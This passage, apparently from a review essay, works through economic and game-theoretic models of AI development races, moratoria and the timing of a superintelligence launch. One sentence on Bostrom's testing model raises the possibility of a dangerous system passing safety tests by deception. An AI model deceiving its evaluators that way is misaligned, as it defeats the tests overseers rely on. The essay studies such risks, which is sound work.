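The first column is a prisoner's dilemma and the second is a trust dilemma. In the third, each state does better by pausing, whatever its rival does. C cancels out in RAND's model but not here, because a state that pauses may still win, in which case its system is safe.

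Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ qW(1 − e^(−B))/(1 − s) − 1,

and to pause even though its rival races when

C ≥ sqW(e^B − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

For equal states these cutoffs are 1.6 and 8.9. Both fall if winning matters less or luck matters more. At σ = 0.2, for example, they are 0.8 and 2.2. (Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the equations somebody always wins.)

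Unequal states can make different choices. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time on equal terms and C is 2. The leader pauses even if the weaker state races, because the leader will probably win anyway. The weaker state races because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

The value of 0.85 affects both the danger and the speed of racing, so changing it moves the two cutoffs in opposite directions.

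| Catastrophe risk if a racer wins | Racer's chance against a pausing equal | C needed to pause with a pausing rival | C needed to pause against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 62% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 82% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 95% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

More dangerous racing makes a mutual halt easier to keep but pausing alone harder, because in this model a more reckless rival is also faster. If the racer's chance stayed at 82 percent, both cutoffs would fall as the danger rose from 5 to 30 percent, from 6.8 to 0.3 and from 32 to 3.1.

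The 15 percent comes from surveys of AI researchers. In one with over 2,700 respondents, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The model requires an estimate of the risk from racing in particular, but these forecasts already include respondents' guesses about how much safety research will happen and how carefully companies will behave.

The assumption that a pause has a safety level of 1 matters at least as much. It means that a moratorium always solves the problem, and the race then ends with a safe superintelligence. If a pause only lowers the risk from 15 to 10 percent, and a racer still wins 82 percent of the time, the harm from catastrophe needed to make a mutual halt stable rises from 1.6 to about 6. If the pause doesn't lower the risk at all, no amount of harm is enough. So the self-interested case for this kind of moratorium weakens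 as alignment gets harder.

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as costly, and they cite polls, open letters and new government safety institutes. These are decent evidence that concern is growing, but they don't show how any government's C compares with 1.6.

### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) leaves out rivals and asks whether society as a whole should accept the risk of extinction from AI. In its first model, AI raises consumption per person by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction for each year of use. Society should stop using AI when a year of life is worth more than 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. In the US, a year of life is currently worth about 6 years of consumption (roughly $250,000, against annual consumption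 of $40,000 per person), and the figure rises as people get richer.

How fast the value of life rises relative to consumption depends on γ, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1 and a quarter as much if γ is 2. With γ = 1, society should use AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has grown 55-fold and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, already below 6, the starting value of life relative to consumption, and society should not start at all. Jones says both risk figures are made up.

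The second model avoids them by treating extinction as a one-time risk when society adopts AI, and finding the largest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite consumption adds little when γ is 2 because there is a limit to how good consumption can make life. On Jones's scale, a year at today's US consumption is worth 6 and a year at infinite consumption only 7. Moving from 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, but ordinary growth would bring half of that gain anyway, so the cutoff is one in fourteen. This limit doesn't apply to longer lives, which is why they raise the cutoffs so much. Caring more about the future lowers the cutoff if lives stay the same length, but raises it if they get longer. With γ = 2, infinite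 consumption and very little discounting, the cutoff is 3 percent without longer lives and 91 percent with them.

The cutoffs therefore range from about 1 to over 90 percent, and none of that variation is related to alignment. A 15 percent risk, the figure Roussel and colleagues use, would be acceptable in some cells of the table and far too high in others.

### Why waiting never helps

In Jones's equations, with γ = 2 and a one-time risk of 4 percent, never adopting AI is worth 325, adopting it now is worth 328, and adopting it in ten years at the same risk is worth 324.9, so waiting looks pointless. But if ten years of research halved the risk, waiting would be worth 330.6, more than either alternative. A model with a fixed risk can't produce that result. Similarly, if the danger will be just as great when a ten-year treaty expires, the treaty only postpones the decision, so it has to be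 permanent. Roussel and colleagues avoid this conclusion only by assuming that the pause works completely.

The modellers mostly know that this is a simplification, and they have reasons for it. Abraham and colleagues wanted a neutral model with few parameters, so that policymakers could separate the risks of the technology itself from those that cooperation could remove. Their long list of possible extensions doesn't include a cost that falls as safety research progresses. In *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), only the order of the payoffs is meant to matter, which is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma. This defence is fair when the order is clear, but when two payoffs are nearly equal, a modest improvement in safety can reverse their order and change which game the players are in.

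Roussel and colleagues worry that more detail would make their model hard to understand. They expect a state in a version with many moves would pause until the next gain in safety was worth less than the chance to get ahead.

Jones gives the best reason for treating the probability of misalignment as fixed. Jones argues that it may be right to delay AI while the risk can still be lowered, and that calculations like these apply once it can't fall any further. On this view, the cutoffs are for a society that has already learned all it can about alignment, and that society would have to recognise that it had. Jones (2025) later took up spending on safety in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

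## When will rivals wait for a safety threshold that rises on its own?

A developer has a reason to wait only if something improves in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh wrote *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety could catch up. In their model, the safety threshold rises steadily whatever the firms do. They ask when two firms that care only about profit will keep to that pace without government enforcement.

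### Two cutoffs for the hazard

Each firm can set its development speed anywhere from 0 to 1 at any moment, and one unit of time at full speed adds 1 to its capability. The safety threshold rises at a rate g, so if g is 0.5, safety methods improve half as fast as a firm can develop. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

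Until then, a firm with capability A, whose rival has capability B, earns profits at a rate of e^(αA − βB), where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. With α = 2 and β = 1, the values in the paper's examples, one more unit of capability multiplies a firm's profits by 7.4 and cuts its rival's to 37 percent of what they were. If both firms advance by one unit, both earn 2.7 times as much.

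Suppose the firms are level and exactly on the threshold. If both pace, they develop at speed g and run no risk. If both race, each gains an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time, and the rival's progress takes back part of the benefit, so profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Extra growth of 0.1 exactly makes up for a hazard of 0.1. Racing together is therefore better for both firms than pacing together when the hazard is below

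(1 − g)(α − β).

A firm whose rival races regardless faces a worse trade. If it slows down alone, it loses the full α on each unit of capability it gives up, because its rival gives up nothing. A leader on the threshold will slow down anyway only if the hazard is above

(1 − g)α.

These two cutoffs divide the possibilities into three ranges. The table gives these ranges for α = 2 and β = 1, with a hazard that is the same at any distance above the threshold.

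| What the firms can sustain | Hazard if g = 0.5 | Hazard if g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| Pacing but not racing | Above 1 | Above 0.2 |

At a hazard of 0.15, the firms are certain to race if safety methods improve half as fast as the firms can develop. If safety methods improve nine tenths as fast, the firms may pace, provided each expects the other to. If the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

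Firms with fast-growing profits tolerate high risk. At g = 0.5, the firms race whenever the hazard is below 0.5, which means a 39 percent chance of disaster within a year if the unit of time is a year. The firms count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

Fiercer rivalry can let firms agree to pace at a lower level of danger, because the more each firm's progress hurts the other, the less they gain by racing together. Raising β from 1 to 1.5 at g = 0.5 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves the second at 1. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, more enmity never reduces the risk.

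### Why one firm cannot simply slow down

Between the cutoffs, both firms would rather pace, but if each expects the other to race, both race. AI executives have described their own position similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

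A numerical example in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* shows how small the obstacle to slowing down can be. The leader is exactly on the threshold and its rival is 0.1 behind. The threshold rises at 0.5, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate (how fast future profits lose value to the firms) is 3. If the leader paces, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Per unit of its initial profit, the leader gets 0.150 during the slowdown and 0.189 from the race that follows, for a total of 0.3396 before rounding. Racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader races because slowing down is worth 1.5 percent less.

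If the rival were going to pace once it caught up, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.37, and the leader would choose it.

Each firm might also promise to pace for as long as the other does, and threaten to race forever if the other ever speeds up. With the exponential profits used here, this threat doesn't extend pacing below the first cutoff, because both firms prefer racing there anyway. If profits grow fast enough to outweigh discounting and danger, cooperating firms can do better than pacing by taking turns, with one racing past the threshold while the other waits, although this exposes everyone to disaster.

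### When the firms are already too far ahead

Firms that are equally advanced and slightly above the safety threshold can pause until it rises to their level. While they wait, their profits don't grow and the danger continues. The further above the threshold they are, the longer they have to wait and the less worthwhile waiting is.

With a constant hazard of 0.8, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm on the threshold and racing is worth 0.36. If the firms are 0.1 above the threshold, it takes 0.2 units of time to catch up, which lowers the value of waiting to 0.33, while racing is still worth 0.36. The break-even distance is about 0.05. Beyond that distance, the firms discount the future so heavily that they race forever, even though doing so at a constant hazard is certain to end in disaster.

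Two racing firms would cover that distance in a tenth of a unit of time. If they negotiate for too long while racing, they can therefore lose the chance to make an agreement that both would have kept on the threshold.

### Does faster safety progress end the race?

A higher g lets firms that keep to the threshold develop faster, so they give up less by pacing. With a constant hazard of 0.15, level firms can sustain pacing once g reaches 0.85, and racing is no longer an equilibrium once g exceeds 0.925. In this case, the race ends without an agreement if safety methods improve quickly enough.

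The result is different if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold. Faster safety progress then reduces both what a firm gains by racing and how quickly the danger builds up, and near g = 1 the two shrink together. Suppose the hazard is 2.5 times the distance, with α, β and the discount rate as before. At g = 0.5 the firms can sustain only racing. At g = 0.9 they can also sustain pacing, but racing remains an equilibrium however close g comes to 1, as it does for any multiple up to 4. So whether faster safety progress can end a race depends partly on how dangerous the first step past the threshold is.

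Research that raises g lets careful firms move faster, but research that makes overshooting the threshold less deadly can backfire. When g = 0.9, racing is not an equilibrium if the hazard is a constant 0.25, but it is the only equilibrium if research lowers that constant to 0.08. Firms that had run no risk would then run one indefinitely.

### Hidden models and mistrust

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see exactly how advanced the other is. In practice, AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm that breaks an agreement can race unseen for the length of the delay, and it has a lasting lead by the time its rival responds.

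The firms can therefore sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. With g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the longest workable delay is about 0.09 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.6, 0.35 at 0.8 and 0.61 at 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or above, they can sustain pacing whatever the delay, because a firm doesn't want to race even if it would never be caught. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator such as METR, which assesses the risks of advanced AI, track their internal progress. But this version of the model assumes that a system poses no danger until it is released. That assumption fits poorly with the METR report they cite, which is about the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

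*Racing to Ruin*, which Fudenberg and Koh finished two months earlier, has no rising threshold. A firm can stop developing but can't start again. The danger comes from development, so it ends when both firms stop, but waiting doesn't make further development safer. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the hazard equals the proportional gain in profit from its further progress. With the exponential profits above, that gain is α. A rising threshold lowers the hazard at which firms stop racing from α to (1 − g)α, because a firm that slows down can still grow at speed g.

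If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, the firms may race until disaster. They may also suspect each other of being the kind of firm that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Detecting a stop faster usually helps, but at moderate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

### A race with a finishing line

In Tan's model too, alignment improves with time and nobody can hurry it. After τ years of safety research, AGI is safe with probability

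π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where λ is a fixed learning rate. The first player to deploy AGI pays a cost I and, if the system is safe, wins a prize V. In the harshest version of the model the other player gets nothing. A disaster costs each of them D. Deploying first is then worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and coming second is worth −(1 − π)D. The disaster term cancels out, so a player prefers to be first whenever πV is greater than I.

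Suppose λ is 0.2 a year, the prize is worth 10, deployment costs 1 and a disaster costs each player 20. Deploying AGI breaks even, on average, only once it is 70 percent safe, which takes about six years. But being first beats being second as soon as AGI is more than 10 percent safe, after about six months. Between those dates, players deploy at an expected loss, in what Tan calls the "suicide region".

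Doubling the learning rate makes deployment earlier but no safer. If the prize is constant, deploying first becomes the better choice after about three months instead of six, and the chance of disaster at that point is still 90 percent.

This comparison assumes that one player is about to deploy. Both players would gain if they could wait. Deploying at year five is worth −2.0 to the player that deploys first. If both waited until year ten and then tossed a coin to decide who deployed, each would average 1.1. But either player could get about 4.9 by deploying shortly before year ten instead of waiting for the coin toss. A rival that expected this would deploy slightly earlier, and the same reasoning, repeated backward from year ten, defeats the agreement to wait.

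In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race has no finishing line. A firm that speeds up pulls ahead gradually, so its rival can see this and respond, and both keep earning profits. A leader that returns to the threshold also removes the danger to itself, so the harm from a disaster still affects its decision. More danger therefore favours pacing in their model, whereas in Tan's it only makes the rush more harmful.

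Whether Tan's picture applies depends mostly on how much the owner of the first AGI would gain. In the example, if a treaty guaranteed the second player more than 42 percent of the prize, neither player would want to deploy first at year five. A player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's also has an extra reason to deploy first, and that reason gets stronger the worse a disaster would be.

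### When the player behind is the danger

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that learn separately instead of sharing one threshold. Each state has a level of knowledge about a risky technology, and in every period it has a fixed chance of reaching the next level. It can wait or deploy any version that its knowledge allows. The most powerful version is the most likely to win and the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A weaker version is safer because the state understands it better, and at the highest level of knowledge no danger remains. Waiting can therefore make deployment safer, but the rival may win first.

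According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the state that is behind can be the more reckless one when the two are bitter rivals and it is capable enough to have a real chance of winning. It takes a risk on a system it barely understands, and the shared risk falls if it catches up, because it can then compete more safely. If it is much further behind, or cares less about losing, it holds back until it has caught up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firm that is behind can race without endangering anyone, because only the leader's capability creates risk.

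Stafford and colleagues also give an example in which a safety improvement backfires. Suppose enmity is fairly low and deploying the most powerful version a state can build carries a disaster risk of just over 20 percent. In the safest equilibrium, neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both deploy a weaker version if they draw level. If research lowers the risk to just under 17 percent, the only equilibrium is one in which both states always deploy the most powerful version they can, and the overall chance of disaster rises. It falls again only if research makes that version much safer still.

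### Who raises the threshold, and who can see it?

In all of these models, safety improves at a rate that no player controls. This is a fair approximation for a small firm that relies on published research, but not for the largest AI companies, which do much of the research themselves. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply, because whoever funds it pays up front while others share the benefit. If so, public grants or a compulsory insurance scheme that made AI companies or their insurers fund research together could raise g. With a constant hazard of 0.15, raising g from 0.8 to 0.9 would be enough to make pacing possible.

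Competition may also lower g. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes competing firms' underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism, but in the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm can race at full speed without moving any researchers away from safety. Tan recognises the same gap and suggests letting each player choose how much to invest, which would give players different chances of building a safe system.

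A pause could change how fast the threshold rises. It might free staff and computing power for alignment research, which would raise the threshold faster and make the wait shorter than the model implies. But if researchers learn mainly by studying each new generation of systems, the threshold would stop rising soon after the firms stopped developing, and firms that paused above it could wait indefinitely without becoming safe.

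The assumption that everyone can see the threshold is at least as doubtful. *Racing to Ruin* partly relaxes it, since its hazard can stand for an unknown level of capability at which disaster strikes. But the firms then can't pace their progress to match a rising threshold, and can only stop. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews laboratory games in which groups pay to avoid crossing a dangerous threshold. Groups usually succeed when they know where the threshold is, but when its position is uncertain, cooperation collapses and disaster is almost guaranteed. Even then, players contribute more than they would if there were no threshold. The players in these games pay into a common effort and don't compete for a lead, so rival AI companies might well do worse.

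Firms could also agree on where the threshold is and be wrong. If both pace along a line slightly above the real threshold, they never drop below it, and the danger never ends. With the hazard of 0.8 used earlier, pacing along the wrong line is worth 0.30 to each firm, compared with 0.36 for racing and 0.40 for pacing along the real threshold.

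## How long should a single planner wait if risk falls with time?

A planner with no rivals never has to launch early to avoid losing a race, but people still die during the wait. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a risky operation. Surgeons may get better at it, but the patient may die before then. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that a superintelligence that works as intended could cure disease and reverse ageing. He counts only people alive now and looks for the launch date that gives them the most years of life on average.

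### The waiting condition

People alive today have about 40 years left on average, which Bostrom represents as a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. In his model, a successful launch lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of 1,400 more years, while a failed launch kills everyone at once.

If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching raises life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33 percent.

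But launching now can be better than never launching and still be worse than launching in five years. Let P be the chance of disaster if the launch happens today, and let it fall at a continuous rate r. A year's wait lowers the risk by about rP, which is worth 1,400rP years of life. It also brings a 2.5 percent chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − P, which costs 0.025 × 1,400 × (1 − P), or 35(1 − P) years. Against that cost, people get one more year of ordinary life. Gains and losses balance when

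1,400rP = 35(1 − P) − 1,

which means the planner should launch once the risk has fallen to

P = 0.0243/(0.025 + r).

Suppose the risk falls by 10 percent of its current level each year (r = 0.105). If the starting risk is 5 percent, each year of delay gains about 7 years of life and loses 32, so the planner should launch immediately. At 20 percent, it gains 29 and loses 27, which justifies a short wait. At 50 percent, it gains 74 and loses about 17, so the planner should wait 9.4 years, until the risk is down to 19 percent. A fifth of the people alive at the start die of ordinary causes during that wait, but waiting raises the average person's life expectancy at the start from 700 years to 910.

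| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | Now | Now | Now | Now | Now |
| 0.1% | 93% | Now | Now | Now | Now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
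| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The delays match those in version 1.0 of the paper, except for the one at a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent a year. The published table lists 14.3 years for that case, the same as the cell next to it. A reader who rebuilt the model reported about 31.4 years in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and Bostrom's formula gives the same figure.

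### Why fast and slow progress both shorten the wait

If the starting risk is 50 percent, the planner should launch immediately when the risk falls by less than about 2.3 percent a year, because a year of research would save fewer lives than would be lost to ordinary mortality. The longest wait, 9.6 years, is best when the risk falls by about 8 percent a year. Faster progress shortens the wait, to 1.7 years at 90 percent a year, because the risk soon becomes so low that there is little to gain from waiting longer.

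The planner may therefore wait only briefly either because research reduces risk quickly or because it reduces risk too slowly to justify waiting. If risk falls by 90 percent a year, the planner launches with a risk of 1 percent. If it falls by 1 percent a year, the planner accepts the full 50 percent risk because research reduces it so slowly. When harder alignment means slower progress, the planner should accept more risk the harder alignment is.

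Other assumptions about what people value also change the answer. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the wait rises from 9.4 years to 11.3 when Bostrom discounts future years of life by 3 percent a year. It falls to 6.7 years when he also makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and rises to 8.4 when he also gives extra years less value the more of them a person already has. With progress of 1 percent a year, the same changes take the wait from zero to 29 years, back to zero and then to 4.4 years. With the 3 percent discount and progress of 10 percent a year, the planner should wait whenever the risk is above 34 percent, even if life after a successful launch would be infinitely good, because a short delay loses only a small part of the benefit.

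### A fast approach and a short pause

Because nobody has a superintelligence to launch yet, Bostrom builds a version of the model in which the planner must first develop AGI and can then pause before deploying it widely. Until AGI exists, safety researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards, they can test the AGI itself in confinement and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress, followed by diminishing returns.

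In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is ten years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then, from 50 percent today to 30 percent when AGI arrives. After that, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for one year, 5 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year from then on. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5 percent a year, and brings the risk down to 16 percent. Pauses of 0.3, 1.3 and 6.3 years recur in Bostrom's results because the assumed rate drops at those points.

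If the planner can also speed up development, the best plan is to skip the ten years of development and still pause for 1.3 years, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch then comes 1.3 years from now at a risk of 26 percent, instead of 11.3 years from now at 16 percent. Existing people should therefore accept ten extra percentage points of extinction risk to avoid ten years of ordinary deaths and delayed benefits.

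The case for pausing late depends on an assumed burst of safety progress just after AGI is built. In this scenario, a year's pause before AGI exists would lower a 50 percent risk only to 47.5 percent, while a year's pause immediately afterwards would lower it to 28.5 percent. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect such a burst but does not measure its size, and without the burst the planner would have much less reason to hurry.

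Pausing late also appears to add little risk because, in this version, a finished AGI itself poses no risk until someone deploys it. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by contrast, a pause stops step risk, but state risk continues at the capability level developers have reached and falls only as safety knowledge grows. That paper's main scenario also places three quarters of the total hazard in the second half of capability development, so a planner who advanced quickly and paused late would probably be waiting at the most dangerous stage.

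Bostrom also considers a planner who doesn't know how risky the system is but can test it. The planner starts by believing that seven levels of risk, from 1 to 99 percent, are equally likely, and runs a test each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth. A system with a 30 percent risk fails a test 30 percent of the time. In the scenario with AGI ten years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to about 2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.7 to 14.8 percent. The gain is small partly because the tests are infrequent and crude. This version also assumes that a dangerous system can't learn to pass the tests by deception, so it still leaves out developers who are confident but wrong.

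### When a pause does harm

In the model, a pause does harm when the risk falls too slowly to make up for the deaths and lost benefits during the wait. It does more harm if the world becomes more dangerous during the pause, for example because near-AGI systems help people make biological weapons or raise the chance of war. If AGI were available today with an 80 percent risk, and the risk then fell on the schedule above, the best pause would be 6.3 years. If ordinary mortality doubled to 5 percent a year during the pause, the best pause would fall to 2.6 years.

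Most of the harms that worry Bostrom are outside the equations. A pause that comes too early could use up the public's willingness to pause later. A pause with an exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving, AI could leap forward when the pause ended, and a temporary ban could also become permanent. Bostrom is more favourable to a leading developer using up its own lead, since that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up, but leads are currently only a few months long. (None of the calculations include a rival who refuses to wait.)

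One commenter objected that many items on this list describe pauses that fail. A treaty that also covered chips and algorithms, for example, would prevent the leap. This is a fair reply to some items, but it assumes a much more ambitious treaty. Bostrom attaches no probabilities to these harms, so the list is a reason to design a pause carefully, but it can't show that pausing would do more harm than good.

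### Ethical objections

Much of the criticism of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* accepts the calculation but objects to what it counts. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on the paper that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and that they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared the paper's standpoint to that of someone who doesn't mind killing others to avoid dying.

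Bostrom replied that the paper examines one part of a complicated ethical question, that he does not endorse its standpoint all things considered, and that governments do far more for current citizens than for distant generations. Habryka answered that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction. This seems right, and even modest concern for the future changes the results a great deal. The reader who found the error in the table also calculated the effect of people giving up 10 percent of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

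Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already worked out a timing rule for a planner concerned with humanity's survival. Waiting makes the launch safer but exposes humanity to other threats, such as engineered pandemics. If b is the yearly hazard of extinction from those threats, humanity gets through with probability e^(−bt)(1 − P), where t is the length of the wait. The planner should launch when the chance of a safe launch, 1 − P, is growing at a proportional rate of exactly b. If the risk falls at rate r, as in Bostrom's model, that happens at

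P = b/(b + r).

Suppose b is 0.1 percent a year. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the planner should launch when the risk falls to 0.9 percent, which would take 29 years if the risk started at 20 percent. Bostrom's planner would wait 8 months. Both planners face the same AI risk and the same rate of safety progress, so the difference comes entirely from whether the harm from waiting is individual deaths or the end of humanity. Binder was surprised that risks of a few percent could so easily be a rational gamble, and warned that selfish actors would accept higher risks.

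The best length of wait also differs among existing people. With a starting risk of 50 percent and progress of 10 percent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off would generally favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

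Because the 97 percent cutoff is based on average life expectancy, it would also allow a launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Almost anyone would find that monstrous. Bostrom replied that the calculation shows only when average life expectancy rises, and that it doesn't establish which risks are acceptable or account for how gains and losses are distributed.

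In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which Häggström finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58, objects partly on behalf of existing people and fears being killed by AI before reaching 65. The formula partly supports this concern, since someone with 25 years left who faces a 50 percent risk, falling by 10 percent a year, should want to wait almost six years. In Bostrom's defence, the paper favours a pause before deployment and disclaims any particular policy. But its advice to move quickly is safe to follow only if someone can guarantee the pause, and Häggström describes a race already under way.

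### Objections to the representation

Other critics question the model's assumptions about the world. If medicine improved without superintelligence, fewer people would die during the wait. Doubling the remaining life expectancy to 80 years lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 15 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 10 percent. Bostrom does calculate the best pause if the death rate before launch falls as low as it would after a successful launch. With AGI ten years away and a 50 percent risk today, the pause grows only from 1.3 to 1.5 years, because the planner still discounts the future by 3 percent a year. At a discount rate of 1.5 percent, it is 6.3 years.

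A commenter complained that the paper never estimates how likely progress in longevity medicine is. Bostrom agreed that such progress would justify a longer wait, but noted that it has been slow and that new treatments need long clinical trials. The omission matters most for long waits, since 20 years leaves far more time for medical advances than a few months.

The rate of safety progress is a bigger weakness. In the simple model, the risk falls by the same fraction every year, whatever anyone spends on research and however hard the remaining problems are. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the planner should launch today if the risk falls by 2 percent a year, but wait almost ten years if it falls by 8 percent. Nobody can measure the rate nearly precisely enough to tell these cases apart. A steady decline also can't represent research that achieves nothing for 15 years and then succeeds.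 After five years without progress, a planner using this model would conclude that waiting was pointless. And if the planner could pay for more alignment research, they would be choosing the rate of progress as well as the launch date.

### When moving faster is safer

Bostrom's planner hurries to save individual lives. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a reason to hurry even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. As Bostrom summarises Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, humanity is in a "time of perils" because it can already build technologies that could destroy it but is still too poor to devote much of its income to protection. As in Jones's models, people value survival more relative to consumption when they get richer, so they spend more on safety. Faster growth can therefore shorten the dangerous period and improve the odds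 of survival, even if it raises the risk in the near term.

Whether moving faster reduces the total risk depends on the balance of state risk and step risk. Suppose humanity needs 100 years at the current pace to get through the dangerous period, with a state risk of 0.002 a year and a step risk of 0.2 however long the period lasts. The cumulative hazard is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which means a 33 percent chance of disaster. At double the speed, the period lasts 50 years and the state risk adds up to only 0.1, so the chance of disaster is 26 percent. The faster path is safer overall, although its hazard in the first year is 50 percent higher.

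Now suppose that safety research lowers both hazards by about 2 percent a year, however fast development goes. The slower path then has a 16 percent chance of disaster and the faster one 17 percent, because the slower path takes most of its risky steps after researchers have learned more. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which takes its split between the two kinds of risk from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, describes the same trade-off for AI. If safety improved with wealth or experience of the technology instead of with time, the faster path would get those improvements sooner and keep its advantage.

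## What follows if safety research builds a stock of knowledge?

Bostrom's planner can choose when to launch but not how fast the risk falls. In Gan's model, a developer can make the risk fall faster by giving safety research more computing power, but that power has to come from serving customers or from work on stronger models. The model, which several of Gan's 2026 papers share, covers the takeoff period, from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work.

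### The takeoff model

The developer gives a share i of its computing power (compute) to customers, x to capability research (the work on stronger models) and s to safety research. At full speed, these shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent. Total compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end, at a rate of

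dF/dt = φ(F)·√(xK).

Here φ(F) is the speed at which a model of capability F does research. It rises tenfold over the period, because stronger models are better researchers. Because of the square root, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. A developer that halves its research share finishes after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is only about four months partly because the developer reaches the later stages when it has more compute.

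Safety knowledge, S, starts at 0 and grows at a rate of

dS/dt = σ·y(s).

Safety productivity, σ, is the knowledge that a month of research adds at the usual 5 percent share. The multiplier y(s) gives the effect of a different share:

y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5·√(s/0.05).

Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer learns something just by studying the models it already has in use. The other half grows with the compute devoted to safety, but with diminishing returns. Raising safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent makes learning about a fifth faster overall, and using all compute for safety makes it only 2.7 times as fast as usual.

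Capability and knowledge together determine the monthly hazard:

[h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S).

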